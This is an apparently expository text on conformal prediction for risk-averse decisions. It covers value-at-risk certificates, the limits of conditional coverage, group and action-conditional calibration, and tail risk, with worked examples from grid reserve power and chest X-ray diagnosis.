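The proof also holds for useless sets. A set that contains every possible outcome has perfect coverage, but its certificate is just the worst possible loss. So the safety argument must also show that a decision-maker doesn't give up much by using sets.

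Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, supply it for decision-makers who care about value at risk. In a single context, the VaR of a decision is the lowest certificate that holds with probability 1 − α. Finite data cannot generally guarantee this for every context separately, so they ask for it only on average. The decision-maker chooses a policy z(·) and a certificate r(·) together:

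$$\min_{z(\cdot),\,r(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\ell(y,z(x))\le r(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

(Their paper uses utilities, which are losses with the sign reversed.) Kiyani and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who sees only the right set does as well as one who can use full knowledge of the distribution, even though no set appears in the problem as stated here. This result corresponds to Simeone's for a single context, but applies to guarantees that hold on average.

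The proof runs the earlier argument backwards. Take any policy and any certificate that meets the constraint, and define

$$U(x)=\{\,y:\ \ell(y,z(x))\le r(x)\,\}.$$

The outcome falls in this set exactly when the certificate holds, so the set has coverage of at least 1 − α. Over this set, the policy's decision has a loss of at most r(x), and the min-max decision's worst-case loss is no higher. Every certified policy therefore has a corresponding set whose min-max decision does at least as well. Andrews and Chen independently reached a similar result for confidence sets, and they credit Kiyani and colleagues with having it first. Kiyani and colleagues add that the equivalence extends to guarantees that must hold separately for each predefined group of contexts. If the guarantee must hold separately for each action, however, the equivalence holds in only one direction, according to *Conformal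 Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026).

A second result concerns a decision-maker who is given a set and knows only that its marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, with α below one half. Kiyani and colleagues show that the worst-case rule is then minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule has a better guaranteed result across all the distributions compatible with that coverage. Their proof imagines an opponent who sees the rule and then chooses the distribution. The opponent can make one context certain to occur and, within its set, pick the outcome that hurts the chosen decision most, so no rule can do better against this opponent than the worst-case rule. This setup is very pessimistic, and anyone with a reasonable forecasting model knows more than the result assumes.

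### The alternative: calibrated probabilities

A forecaster could report probabilities instead of a set. Her forecasts are calibrated if, across all the occasions when she gives the same probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies. Kiyani and colleagues compare their result to a known one, that someone who maximizes expected utility has no better rule for acting on calibrated forecasts than to treat each one as true and choose the best action. In their view, calibrated probabilities suit risk-neutral decision-makers just as prediction sets suit those who care about VaR.

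The difference shows up in the losses from their medical experiment, which has four possible conditions and four possible actions. Subtracting their utilities from 10 gives:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. The expected loss is 1 for no action and 5.6 for more tests, so a risk-neutral doctor does nothing. A set that covers this patient's condition with 95% probability must contain both possibilities. The worst loss is then 10 for no action and 6 for more tests, so a doctor following the min-max rule orders more tests.

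If the probabilities are reversed, the risk-neutral doctor switches to quarantine, with an expected loss of 0.8. The set hasn't changed, so the min-max rule still prescribes tests. It ignores the fact that one condition is nine times as likely as the other. A doctor who cares only about the loss level exceeded at most 5% of the time doesn't need that information, but most patients would probably say it matters.

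### The best sets

The equivalence result holds for the best possible set, which Kiyani and colleagues also derive. They begin with a single context x. For any coverage level t, let θ(x, t) be the lowest loss bound that some decision meets with probability t. The best set with that coverage contains every outcome for which this decision's loss is at most θ(x, t).

It remains to decide how much coverage each context should get, since only the average has to reach 1 − α. The answer depends on one number, β, which works like a price paid for coverage. Each context gets the coverage

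$$t(x)=\arg\min_{t\in[0,1]}\ \{\theta(x,t)-\beta t\},$$

and β is set so that the average comes to 1 − α. Contexts in which extra coverage raises the certificate only a little get more of it.

Suppose the operator in the reserve-power example wants the lowest average certificate with 90% coverage, and her rule may depend only on whether the day is calm or stormy. Her best sets then have no lower limit, and the certificate equals the capacity she holds.

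| | Calm days | Stormy days | Average certificate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 90% coverage, 106 MW | 90% coverage, 126 MW | 108.3 | 114 |
| Lowest average certificate | 95% coverage, 108 MW | 42% coverage, 96 MW | 107.1 | 129 |

Forecast errors are four times as large on stormy days, so coverage costs more on those days and the optimal plan shifts it to calm days. The operator would hold less than the forecast demand on stormy days, and her average cost on those days would be about 299, compared with 145 under equal coverage. This plan still meets the marginal guarantee, but imposing the constraint separately on calm and stormy days would rule it out.

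The best sets at different coverage levels also need not be nested. With an ordinary conformal score, raising the coverage only adds outcomes to a set. Here, changing the coverage can change the decision, and the set changes with it. For example, a patient might be healthy with 45% probability and otherwise have one of the three diseases, each with some probability. The best set with 45% coverage contains only "healthy", and the decision is no action. The best set with 55% coverage contains only the three diseases, and the decision is more tests, with a worst-case loss of 3. No threshold on a single fixed score can produce both sets, so the five-step recipe from the previous section can miss the best set.

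### Risk-Averse Calibration

All this assumes a known distribution. Kiyani and colleagues' practical algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), replaces it with the probabilities from any trained model and then corrects for the model's errors on held-out data. It applies to problems with a finite list of outcomes, such as diagnoses, and works as follows:

1. Treat the model's probabilities as true, and compute θ(x, t) and the decision that achieves it for each context and coverage level.
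2. For any value of β, use the formula above to choose the coverage for each context. This gives a trial set for every held-out case and for the new one.
3. Take each possible outcome of the new case in turn and pretend that it is the true one. Find the smallest β at which at least a share 1 − α of all n + 1 cases fall inside their trial sets.
4. Keep the outcome if it lies in the new case's trial set at that β. The outcomes kept form U(x).
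5. Choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over U(x), and report that loss as the certificate.

The sets have at least 1 − α marginal coverage if the cases are exchangeable. When step 3 reaches the true outcome, it treats the new case exactly like the n held-out ones, so the new case is as likely as any other to be among those covered.

The medical experiment used a public collection of chest X-rays with the four conditions in the table. Kiyani and colleagues trained an image classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They compared RAC with a method that calibrated the classifier's probabilities and took the action with the highest expected utility, and with methods that built conformal sets from three existing scores and applied the min-max rule.

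The expected-utility method had the best average utility, as theory predicts, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. RAC with α at 2% did so for less than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. RAC also gave better certificates than the other set-based methods at every α tested, and higher average utility. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, RAC with α at 5% recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but its average utility was 15% lower.

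The 60% figure is evidence that the classifier was weak. With the losses in the table, "no action" has a lower expected loss than "more tests" only if the probability of "healthy" is above 54%. So for most COVID-19 patients, the calibrated model must have assigned "healthy" a higher probability than all three diseases combined. A better classifier would have left RAC with less to correct. But this can also count in RAC's favour, since the guarantee is meant to protect against a weak model.

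The losses are a weaker point, because Kiyani and colleagues had ChatGPT write the utility table and a clinical justification for it. They describe it as a proof of concept and say that a real application would need a more principled table that reflects the interests of everyone involved. A 5% drop in average utility is therefore measured on a scale that no doctor or patient has endorsed.

### Counting the losses outside the set

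Like VaR, the min-max rule takes no account of how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets and change the objective to expected loss. They suppose that the outcome lies in U(x) with probability at least 1 − α and that an opponent may otherwise choose its distribution freely. The highest expected loss he can inflict on decision z is

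$$\ell_{\text{in}}(z)+\alpha\,\max\{0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(z)-\ell_{\text{in}}(z)\},$$

where ℓ_in and ℓ_out are the decision's worst losses inside and outside the set. If the worst outcome of all lies outside, he gives it the full probability α. The best decision is the one that minimizes this sum, and with α at zero it is the min-max decision again.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the original loss table and with a second one, in which the loss from doing nothing for a sick patient or giving the wrong treatment is ten times as large. When the set contains only "healthy", the min-max rule recommends no action under both tables, because the worst loss from no action within the set is zero. Under the second table, Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 100α for no action and 6 for more tests, so their rule recommends more tests once α exceeds 6%. Under the original table, the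 formula gives only 10α for no action, and their rule still recommends it at any reasonable α.

Their full method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, also designs the sets for this objective. With the original losses, averaged over 20 random data splits, it made fewer critical mistakes (choosing the worst possible action for a patient's condition) than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. With the tenfold losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while the new method's loss stayed stable and close to that of the expected-utility method. The new method also made almost no critical mistakes.

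A similar pattern appeared in a toy driving problem built from road images, where the choices were to stop, keep going, move left or move right. A collision counted as a loss of 60 and a needless stop as a loss of 6. RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 3%.

The formula needs a finite upper limit on the loss, and it assumes coverage of 1 − α in every context, which conformal calibration doesn't provide. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the rule helps under marginal coverage. Their sets keep the usual marginal guarantee, but the expected loss they compute is not a guaranteed bound in each case.

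So the two rules are each minimax optimal for a different objective, and CVaR would lead to a third rule. Kiyani and colleagues leave CVaR outside their scope. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) finds that the best decision for CVaR minimizes the expected amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold. Finding that decision requires estimated probabilities for the bad outcomes, which a set alone doesn't supply.

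### A limit on how often, for a stated loss

In engineering and medicine, "safe" usually means that serious harm is very unlikely. The guarantee here instead limits how often a loss exceeds a figure announced beforehand, its certificate. With α at 2% and a thousand patients, up to 20 patients may be expected to have losses above their certificates, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far above.

A valid certificate is not necessarily reassuring. If U(x) contains all four conditions in the X-ray table, the min-max decision is to order more tests, with a certificate of 6, the loss from testing a healthy patient unnecessarily. If the only actions available were no action and antibiotics, the certificate would be 8. Both figures are correct bounds, but they don't settle whether a loss of 8 is acceptable. A doctor can still use a high certificate as a warning that the data do not support any low-risk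 choice, and then fall back on a default or ask a colleague.

The people who deploy the method also have to choose α, with little help from the theory. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), which discusses decisions that treat a set estimate as if it contained the truth, suggests that researchers would do well to stop fixing the coverage level in advance. A hospital that sets α at 10% because statisticians often do has made a decision about its patients, and it can't use the proof or the calibration to check whether that decision was right.

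## Does the guarantee hold for the case at hand?

The guarantee described so far holds on average over contexts. An operator who has just read a storm forecast wants to know how often her certificate holds on stormy days, which marginal coverage doesn't measure.

Chenreddy and Delage illustrate this with an extreme case, a set that contains every possible outcome in some contexts and is empty in the others. If the contexts with the full set come up 90% of the time, the set has exactly 90% marginal coverage, but it is useless in every context. When the set is full, the robust decision must guard against every possible outcome. An empty set has no worst outcome, so the min-max rule has no basis for preferring one decision to another.

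Nobody would build such a set on purpose, but the plain absolute-error score can produce a milder version of it.

### One width for calm and stormy days

Suppose the operator uses the same interval width every day, about 10 MW on either side of the forecast as in the second section, and so always holds 110 MW. The table compares this with the first section's separate intervals for calm and stormy days.

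| | Calm days | Stormy days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, one width | 96% | 39% | 90% |
| Coverage, separate widths | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Days with a shortage per year, one width | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Days with a shortage per year, separate widths | 16 | 2 | 18 |

Both plans have the same marginal coverage and the same number of shortages. With a single width, however, about 61% of the shortages fall on the stormy 10% of days, when they also tend to be larger. Her certificate is 110 MW every day, and it holds on 95% of all days but only 69% of stormy ones. The single width also saves little capacity, since the separate intervals require 110.7 MW on average.

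The gap can be much wider than this. If a group makes up a share δ of all cases, its miscoverage rate can be as high as α/δ, because all the misses could fall within it. With α at 10%, a group containing half of all cases could have 20% miscoverage, and a group containing a tenth of them might never be covered. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor tells each patient how far a drug will probably lower their blood pressure, and her statements are right 95% of the time. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

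Some methods widen the gap deliberately, as the plan with the lowest average certificate did in the previous section.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage in every context

Ideally, the operator would have conditional coverage,

$$P\big(y\in U(x)\mid x\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\quad\text{for almost every context } x,$$

where "almost every" means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero. She would also like this to hold with a finite amount of data and without any assumption about the distribution, as marginal coverage does.

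Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still produce useful prediction sets. Barber and colleagues give a version for data drawn independently from one distribution. If a method achieves conditional coverage whatever that distribution is, its sets have infinite expected length at almost every context that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

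The proof's main idea is that a finite sample contains no information about contexts missing from it. For example, the context might be tomorrow's forecast wind speed, measured so finely that no value comes up twice. A band around tomorrow's value can be made narrow enough to have a tiny probability ε. The chance that any of n past days falls inside the band is at most nε, which shrinks towards zero as the band narrows.

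A second world could be identical to the real one except inside the band, where demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some huge number L. The guarantee must hold in this world too, so the method's set for tomorrow must contain, on average, at least 90% of the range from 0 to L. The past data almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method must return a set that is practically as long in the real world. Since L can be any number, the expected length has no upper limit.

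If demand can only lie between 0 and 200 MW, then by the same argument any method with the full guarantee must produce sets with an expected length of at least 180 MW. The operator could achieve this minimum by choosing at random, using the whole range with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. This gives 90% coverage in every context, and it is Chenreddy and Delage's degenerate set with the empty cases chosen at random.

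The obstacle also arises outside prediction sets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome in a given context without assumptions.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution. It doesn't apply to the reserve-power example as long as "calm" and "stormy" are the only contexts, because each of them recurs many times. With more contexts, an operator can assume that the distribution of errors changes smoothly with wind speed. If so, days with similar winds are informative about tomorrow, and methods that use them approach conditional coverage as the data grow. A method can also have good conditional coverage in practice without a guarantee, as Chenreddy and Delage report for their training penalty on uneven coverage.

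### Asking for less

One compromise is to require coverage for every group that isn't too small. Barber and colleagues study a version in which coverage must be at least 1 − α in every set of contexts with total probability at least δ.

A crude way to guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up a share δ of the population is to aim for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most a share α of it. For 95% coverage in every tenth of the population, everybody needs 99.5% sets. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no distribution-free method can give this guarantee with sets of substantially shorter expected length.

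To get 90% coverage on any group of days that makes up a tenth of the total, the operator would need 99% marginal coverage. With a single width, she would have to hold 133 MW every day, the capacity she needs for storms, as she would with the fixed set of classical robust optimization.

The requirement is so hard to meet because it covers every conceivable group, including collections of contexts that have in common only that the method fails in them. A patient would care about coverage among people similar to her, and an operator about coverage during storms or heatwaves. Guarantees become achievable when someone specifies such groups in advance.

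### Coverage within named groups

The simplest method of this type is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. It divides the held-out cases into groups and computes a separate threshold for each, so the rank argument applies within every group.

Setting a separate threshold for stormy days requires more data. For 90% coverage, the operator needs at least 9 held-out stormy days, which means about 90 held-out days in total. With 99 held-out days, about 10 would be stormy, and her storm threshold would be the largest of those ten scores. Her actual coverage on future stormy days would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 when all 99 days share a threshold.

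Mondrian groups also cannot overlap, so an operator who cares about storms, Sundays and public holidays has to treat every combination as a separate group. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would have no data.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve the problem of overlaps and go further. They start from the fact that coverage equals 1 − α in every context if and only if

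$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{y\in U(x)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every function } f,$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the outcome is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The function f assigns a weight to each context. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation is marginal coverage. If f is 1 on stormy days and 0 on calm ones, it is coverage on stormy days. Since no useful method can satisfy the equation for all functions, the user picks a class of them, called F, and the method satisfies it for that class.

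Ordinary calibration can be seen as a fitting problem. The threshold q is the number that best fits the scores under the pinball loss. This loss adds 1 − α for every unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for every unit by which it falls below. With α at 10%, an excess is penalized nine times as heavily as a shortfall of the same size, so the best fit is the 90th percentile. The operator's unequal costs push her capacity above the forecast in the same way.

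Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a function g(x) from the class F. For a list of groups G, which may overlap, it has the form

$$g(x)=\sum_{G}\beta_G\,\mathbf 1\{x\in G\}.$$

With three groups (all days, stormy days and Sundays), the threshold on a stormy Sunday is the sum of three fitted numbers, one per group. For each possible outcome of the new day, the method adds the day to the held-out data with that outcome, refits the threshold function g, and keeps the outcome if its score is at most g(x). A shortcut finds the cutoff without refitting g for every outcome.

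At the best fit, no small change to g within the class can lower the total loss. If no score lies exactly on its threshold, this means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(x_i)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{s_i\le g(x_i)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)=0\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

When f picks out stormy days, exactly 90% of the stormy days in the enlarged data are covered. The fit treated the new day like all the others, so if it is stormy, it has the same 90% chance of being covered. This last step fails if the fit leaves out the new day, as an earlier method by Jung and colleagues does. In simulations, that method's coverage was noticeably too low when it fitted one coefficient for every 10 or 20 held-out cases.

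Scores do sometimes lie exactly on the threshold, which makes the sets somewhat too large. For independent data and continuous scores, coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(x\in G)}.$$

With 999 held-out days and only the calm and stormy groups, coverage on stormy days is between 90% and 92%. With 20 groups, the upper bound for stormy days would be 110%, which is uninformative because coverage can't exceed 100%. The lower bound still holds, but the operator may be using much wider sets than she needs. Gibbs and colleagues also have a randomized version that achieves coverage of exactly 1 − α.

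### Coverage over reweightings

The class F can contain functions other than group indicators. Any nonnegative f in F describes a possible future in which some contexts are more common and others rarer. Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α in each of these futures, provided that the distribution of outcomes within each context stays the same.

If storms became three times as common and made up 30% of days, the operator's single width would cover 79% of days instead of 90%. In a similar two-group example, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* explains that the threshold is too low because easy cases are over-represented in the held-out data. If the operator's class contains a function for calm days and another for stormy ones, coverage stays at 90% for any mix of the two. An earlier method, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*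 (2019), handled a single shift that the user had to know in advance.

The user must still choose the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that people typically don't know which shifts to expect, and that the stronger guarantee can make the sets larger and less useful. Choosing a very rich class as a precaution doesn't work, because once the class has as many free coefficients as there are cases, g can fit every score exactly and the method returns every possible outcome.

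For rich classes, Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps g smooth. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the size of the error can be estimated from the fit. They demonstrate this on violent crime data, using 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They ask for exact coverage when communities are weighted by the share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents, and only approximate coverage with respect to age, income and other features.

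Over 200 random splits of the data, ordinary calibration reached its 90% target only on the overall average, while the new method also reached it under all four racial weightings. The new method also did better in communities where one racial group's share was especially high, although the class contained no such groups. The estimates showed that the new method's sets covered too few older communities and too many with high median incomes. An analyst can see these weak spots before anyone uses the sets, which is useful even when she cannot remove them.

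Chenreddy and Delage wrote in 2024 that it was unclear what such partial guarantees imply for robust decisions. The certificate, at least, carries over, because the two-line proof from the previous section works inside any group. If the set contains the outcome on 90% of stormy days, the loss stays within the certificate on at least 90% of them. This does not settle how much the decisions cost, because wider sets for one group lead to more cautious decisions for that group.

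### Safe on average, unsafe for surgery

Doctors may want a guarantee for a different kind of group, the patients who receive a particular treatment. Suppose a policy gives 950 of 1,000 patients a drug and sends 50 to surgery. The certificate fails for 19 of the drug patients and 30 of the surgery patients. That is 49 failures in 1,000, so the policy meets a 5% limit even though the certificate fails for 60% of the surgery patients.

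Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues address this problem in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*. They require the certificate to hold for each action a separately:

$$P\big(\ell(y,z(x))\le r(x)\ \big|\ z(x)=a\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The uncertainty sets determine which patients are sent to surgery, so nobody can name the members of that group in advance. Suppose coverage among surgery patients is too low, and the hospital enlarges their sets to correct it. For some of them, the larger set includes a condition for which surgery would be disastrous, so the min-max rule switches them to the drug. Coverage then changes in both the surgery group and the drug group. The enlarged sets may be too large for the patients who remain in the surgery group, or still too small. Mondrian calibration and Gibbs and colleagues' method both require groups that stay fixed while the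 thresholds are computed.

Zhu and colleagues extend Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm from the previous section. Instead of RAC's single price β for coverage, the new algorithm has a separate price β_a for each action. It chooses the coverage

$$t(x)=\arg\min_{t\in[0,1]}\ \big\{\theta(x,t)-\beta_{a(x,t)}\,\big(t-(1-\alpha)\big)\big\},$$

where θ(x, t) is again the lowest loss bound that some action meets with probability t, and a(x, t) is that action. If surgery has a high price, choosing it with less than the target coverage incurs a large penalty. The prices are found as follows:

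1. Add the new patient to the held-out ones, pretending that one of the possible conditions is the true one.
2. Use the current prices to compute an action and a trial set for every patient.
3. For each action, find the share of its patients whose true condition is in their trial set. Raise the action's price if the share is below 1 − α and lower it if the share is above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, since the new prices may have changed the actions. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 300 rounds in their medical experiment.
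5. Keep the condition if it is in the new patient's trial set at the final prices, then start again with the next condition.

The algorithm then applies the min-max rule to the conditions it kept. Zhu and colleagues state a finite-sample guarantee of at least 1 − α for each action, assuming exchangeable data. Their proof conditions on the action the algorithm assigns to the new patient when given the patient's true condition. The final decision comes from a set that combines several fits, one for each condition, and could be a different action if the fits disagree. With plenty of data the fits should be nearly identical, but the proof doesn't cover the case where they aren't.

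The main experiment used the chest X-rays and the ChatGPT-written utilities from the RAC study, with α set to 5%. A critical error is choosing an action that has a very harmful result for the patient.

| | RAC | One price per action |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Patients sent to quarantine | 0% | 2.7% |
| Patients sent for more tests | 68.4% | 91.3% |
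| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Conditions in the set, out of four | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Coverage over all patients | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Coverage for one rarely chosen action | 87.1% | 92.7% |

RAC slightly exceeded its target overall but fell almost 8 points short for the rarely chosen action. The new method closed most of that gap and made critical errors less than a tenth as often, with sets only about 4% larger. It was the only method tested that ever chose quarantine. Its average certificate was slightly worse than RAC's, as expected from a stricter requirement.

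But the sets still excluded fewer than one of the four conditions on average, and 91% of patients were sent for more tests. Under this utility table, a doctor who ordered tests for everybody would presumably have made no critical errors either. Much of the improvement may come from testing people whom RAC would have sent home. And 92.7% is still below the 95% target, which could be due to chance or to the approximate search for the prices.

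In a stress test, Zhu and colleagues reduced the frequency of the rare action in the held-out data from 5.3% to 0.1%, and coverage stayed at about 93%. This offers limited reassurance because, at 0.1%, the held-out data would include only about two patients who received that action, and computing a 95% threshold from such patients alone would require at least 19.

A second experiment, on film recommendations, had only two actions, to recommend or not. The new method had reliable coverage for both, and its average utility was within 5% of RAC's.

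Certifying each action can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose a specialized treatment is excellent for a few easily recognized patients and bad for everyone else, while a standard treatment is fairly good for all. A free policy could give the specialized treatment only to those few patients. A policy built from sets must certify that treatment for everyone the min-max rule assigns to it, including borderline patients, so it may need larger sets or fall back on the standard treatment.

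The method works only with a finite list of actions, because it fits a separate parameter for each one. Zhu and colleagues tested it with up to ten actions, using a utility table they had extended by hand, and found critical error rates of 0.21% to 0.35%, compared with 3.35% to 4.70% for RAC. A grid operator can choose any capacity, so she would have to round to steps of, say, 5 MW and also divide demand into a finite number of levels. The guarantee would then hold for each step, but finer steps would leave fewer past days for each. A route planner with thousands of roads has too many possible routes to calibrate each one. Zhu and colleagues suggest making the parameter a smooth function of the action, but their proof doesn't cover that.

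## What happens when the guarantee fails?

Even if the certificate holds on 90% of stormy days and for 90% of surgery patients, as the previous section's methods intend, it can fail in the remaining 10% of each group, and the guarantee does not limit the losses in those cases.

For example, suppose an operator expects a shortage on 5% of days and has two plans. In the first, she buys emergency power from a neighbouring grid, and a day with a shortage costs 150 units. In the second, she cuts off a district, and such a day costs 2,000. All other days cost 108 under both plans. With α at 5%, both plans have a VaR of 108, and a certificate of 108 is valid for both. If ordinary days cost 107 under the second plan, an operator who minimizes VaR would choose it, although its average cost would be about 202, compared with 110 for the first.

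In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, Farzaneh and Simeone simulate a radio base station that aims a beam at a phone. The station's estimate of the phone's direction is off by 3 degrees to one side or the other. With α at 30%, the value-at-risk (VaR) rule aims near the middle as long as both errors are reasonably likely. Once one error has a probability of 70%, the rule suddenly aims entirely at that side, because the remaining 30% of cases no longer affect the VaR. The average loss in the worst 30% of cases then goes up.

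### How much power is missing?

In the reserve-power example, the single interval width of about 10.1 MW gave the operator the same number of shortages as separate widths for calm and stormy days. The shortages differ greatly in size, however. If forecast errors are normal with standard deviation σ and she holds w MW more than the forecast, the average amount of unserved demand is

$$\sigma\,\big[\varphi(k)-k\,(1-\Phi(k))\big],\qquad k=w/\sigma,$$

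where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Days without a shortage count as zero in this average.

| | Calm days | Stormy days |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10.1/σ | 2.02 | 0.505 |
| Probability of a shortage | 2.2% | 30.7% |
| Average unserved demand | 0.040 MW | 3.93 MW |
| Share of all days | 90% | 10% |
| Contribution to the overall average | 0.036 MW | 0.393 MW |

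The contributions add up to an overall average of 0.429 MW, of which stormy days account for 0.393 MW, or about 92%. Only 61% of the shortages fall on stormy days, but a shortage averages 12.8 MW on a stormy day and 1.9 MW on a calm one. With separate widths, the overall average would be 0.136 MW, less than a third as much.

### Rare events need long records

The operator could make failures rarer by choosing a very small α, but she would need many held-out cases. A finite conformal set requires at least 1/α − 1 of them (explained in the second section), or 9,999 for an α of 0.01%. At one case per day, collecting them takes about 27 years, or about 270 years if she wants the same protection for stormy days separately. With fewer cases, the set contains every possible demand. If demand has no known upper limit, every capacity then has an infinite worst-case loss, and the min-max rule cannot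 choose between them.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, point out that regulators often require such high confidence for floods and financial crises. Their method extrapolates from the largest held-out scores. Above a high threshold u, it approximates the distribution of the scores by a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tails of distributions. If a share p of the scores exceeds u, the threshold for miscoverage α is

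$$q=u+\frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

where σ_u measures the spread of the scores above u, and ξ measures how heavy the tail is.

Suppose the operator has 1,000 held-out days, and 50 of them have scores above u = 8 MW, with σ_u = 3 MW. For an α of 0.01%, the formula gives 27 MW if ξ is close to zero, 45 MW if it is 0.2 and 91 MW if it is 0.4. An estimate of ξ from 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.17, so the operator can hardly distinguish these cases from the data.

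Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for q instead of the estimate. They prove that this gives the desired coverage if the confidence interval is correct. Whether the interval is correct depends on the tail model, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method achieves its coverage only asymptotically and under certain assumptions. The operator gets a finite set but loses the guarantee that holds for any distribution and any sample size.

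### An unlucky calibration sample

The operator's actual coverage depends on which held-out days she drew, and with about 100 days its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. If cases are independent and scores are continuous, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of held-out days and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the parameters are 91 and 10, and about one operator in 18 would have coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration sample occurs.

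*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers 1,000 held-out cases enough for most purposes. With that many cases and α at 10%, the actual failure rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Rare events are more difficult because the variation can be large compared with α. With α at 1% and the minimum of 99 cases, there is a 37% chance that the actual failure rate exceeds 1% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 2%. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, the operator needs 299 cases. For a limit of 0.01%, she needs about 30,000, or 82 years of daily data.

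### Many failures at once

A hospital or grid company usually makes many decisions with the same threshold. If the calibration sample was unlucky, all of them have too little protection. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the coverage over a batch of new cases follows a beta-binomial distribution, which reflects chance variation in both the calibration sample and the new cases. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution for exchangeable data and finds that, for a given batch size, it depends only on α and n.

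For instance, if a hospital uses 100 held-out cases to set the threshold for 1,000 new patients, with α at 10%, it should expect about 99 outcomes to fall outside their sets. The standard deviation of this number is 31 because all the patients share one threshold. It would be about 9 if the failure rate were fixed and the patients were independent.

Failures can also have a common cause. Suppose a company runs 1,000 substations, and each has a 5% chance of a shortage each day. If the shortages are independent, about 50 substations run short on a typical day, and their neighbours can help. If the shortages all come from region-wide storms, there may be none on 95% of days and 1,000 on the other 5%. In both situations, the average is 50 a day and each substation's certificate holds with 95% probability. The guarantee applies to one new case at a time, so it can hold equally well whether failures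 are scattered or cause a regional blackout.

The company could instead treat the whole network as one decision and calibrate the total loss. Each day then counts as one held-out case. Pooling 99 days of data from 1,000 substations would not provide 99,000 exchangeable cases, because scores from the same day resemble each other.

A cruder solution is to lower α at every substation. If the company wants at most a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 certificates fails, and knows nothing about how failures are related, it has to set α at 0.01% for each. That again takes at least 9,999 days of data.

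### Harm that the loss function leaves out

The certificate limits the loss ℓ(y, z) to r(x), but ℓ includes only the harms someone has written into it. If the real harm is ℓ plus some omitted harm m, it can reach r(x) + m even when the certificate holds. Calibration provides no information about m, because the held-out scores and losses don't contain it.

In the reserve-power example, the loss function adds 20 units for every missing megawatt, whether the power cut affects an empty warehouse or a patient on a ventilator at home. It also leaves out the pollution from the plants that provide the reserve. If a dirty plant is slightly cheaper than a clean one, the optimizer will choose the dirty one, and a larger uncertainty set will make it run more of that plant's capacity. Being more cautious about the stated loss can therefore increase the harm it omits.

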